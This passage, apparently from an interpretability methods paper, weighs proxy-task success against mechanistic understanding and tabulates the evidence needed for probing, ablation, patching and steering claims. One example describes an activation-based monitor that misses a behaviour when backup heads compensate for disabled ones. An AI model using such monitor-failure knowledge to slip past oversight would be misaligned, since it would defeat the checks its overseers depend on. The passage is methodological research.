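Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy may not carry over to other situations. They accept that practical success may be enough for exploration, but argue that safety-critical uses require understanding why a method works and when it will stop working. Their objection applies to probes built on sparse autoencoders, which can fail when the type of text changes because the training data didn't determine which features should generalise.

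The pragmatic view is therefore enough for claims about tested conditions, but not for claims about untested conditions or claims that the model uses a concept. For example, a monitor that tracks only the name mover heads might work on ordinary prompts but miss the behaviour if a later edit disables those heads and the backup heads compensate.

Knowing the mechanism doesn't guarantee that a method will work under new conditions, because the model might use a different mechanism there, so researchers have to test whether the explanation still holds. Joshi and colleagues count stress tests as evidence that can rule out alternative explanations, so a pragmatist who tests a method widely collects much of the evidence they ask for. The two views differ most about conditions that nobody can test in advance. A good score on a proxy task gives little guidance there, but an explanation that has survived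 attempts to refute it gives some reason to expect success or failure.

### Evidence and what to hold fixed

The table lists the evidence for each claim about a concept C.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What must be held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier can read C from the activations | A probe that predicts C on held-out text and does better than on randomly assigned labels | Anything that varies with C in the training text and could let the probe succeed without C |
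| Changing C's representation changes outputs on average | Edits on a representative sample of prompts, compared with control edits of the same size | The choice of prompts, the editing rule, the output measure and the other concepts in the activation |
| Changing C's representation changed this output | A rerun of the same prompt with the edit | The prompt, the weights, the other concepts and any random draws |
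| This output would not have occurred without C's representation | A rerun with C's representation removed, using a stated replacement value | The same as for a change to this output, while later components remain free to respond |
| C's representation caused this output despite a backup | A rerun with C's representation removed that no longer gives the output | The prompt, the weights, any random draws, and the backups at their values from the original run |
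| C's representation is the only route | Denoising and noising that each have their full effect, on many pairs of prompts | Everything except C in each pair of prompts, and everything outside the patch until the patch affects it |
| Steering can control the behaviour | Results with and without the vector on representative prompts, including side effects | The prompts, the sampling settings and the strength of the vector |
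| The model uses the steering direction without being steered | Activity along the direction when the behaviour occurs naturally, and loss of the behaviour when the researcher removes the direction | Other concepts, any backups at their original values, and later activations within their normal range |
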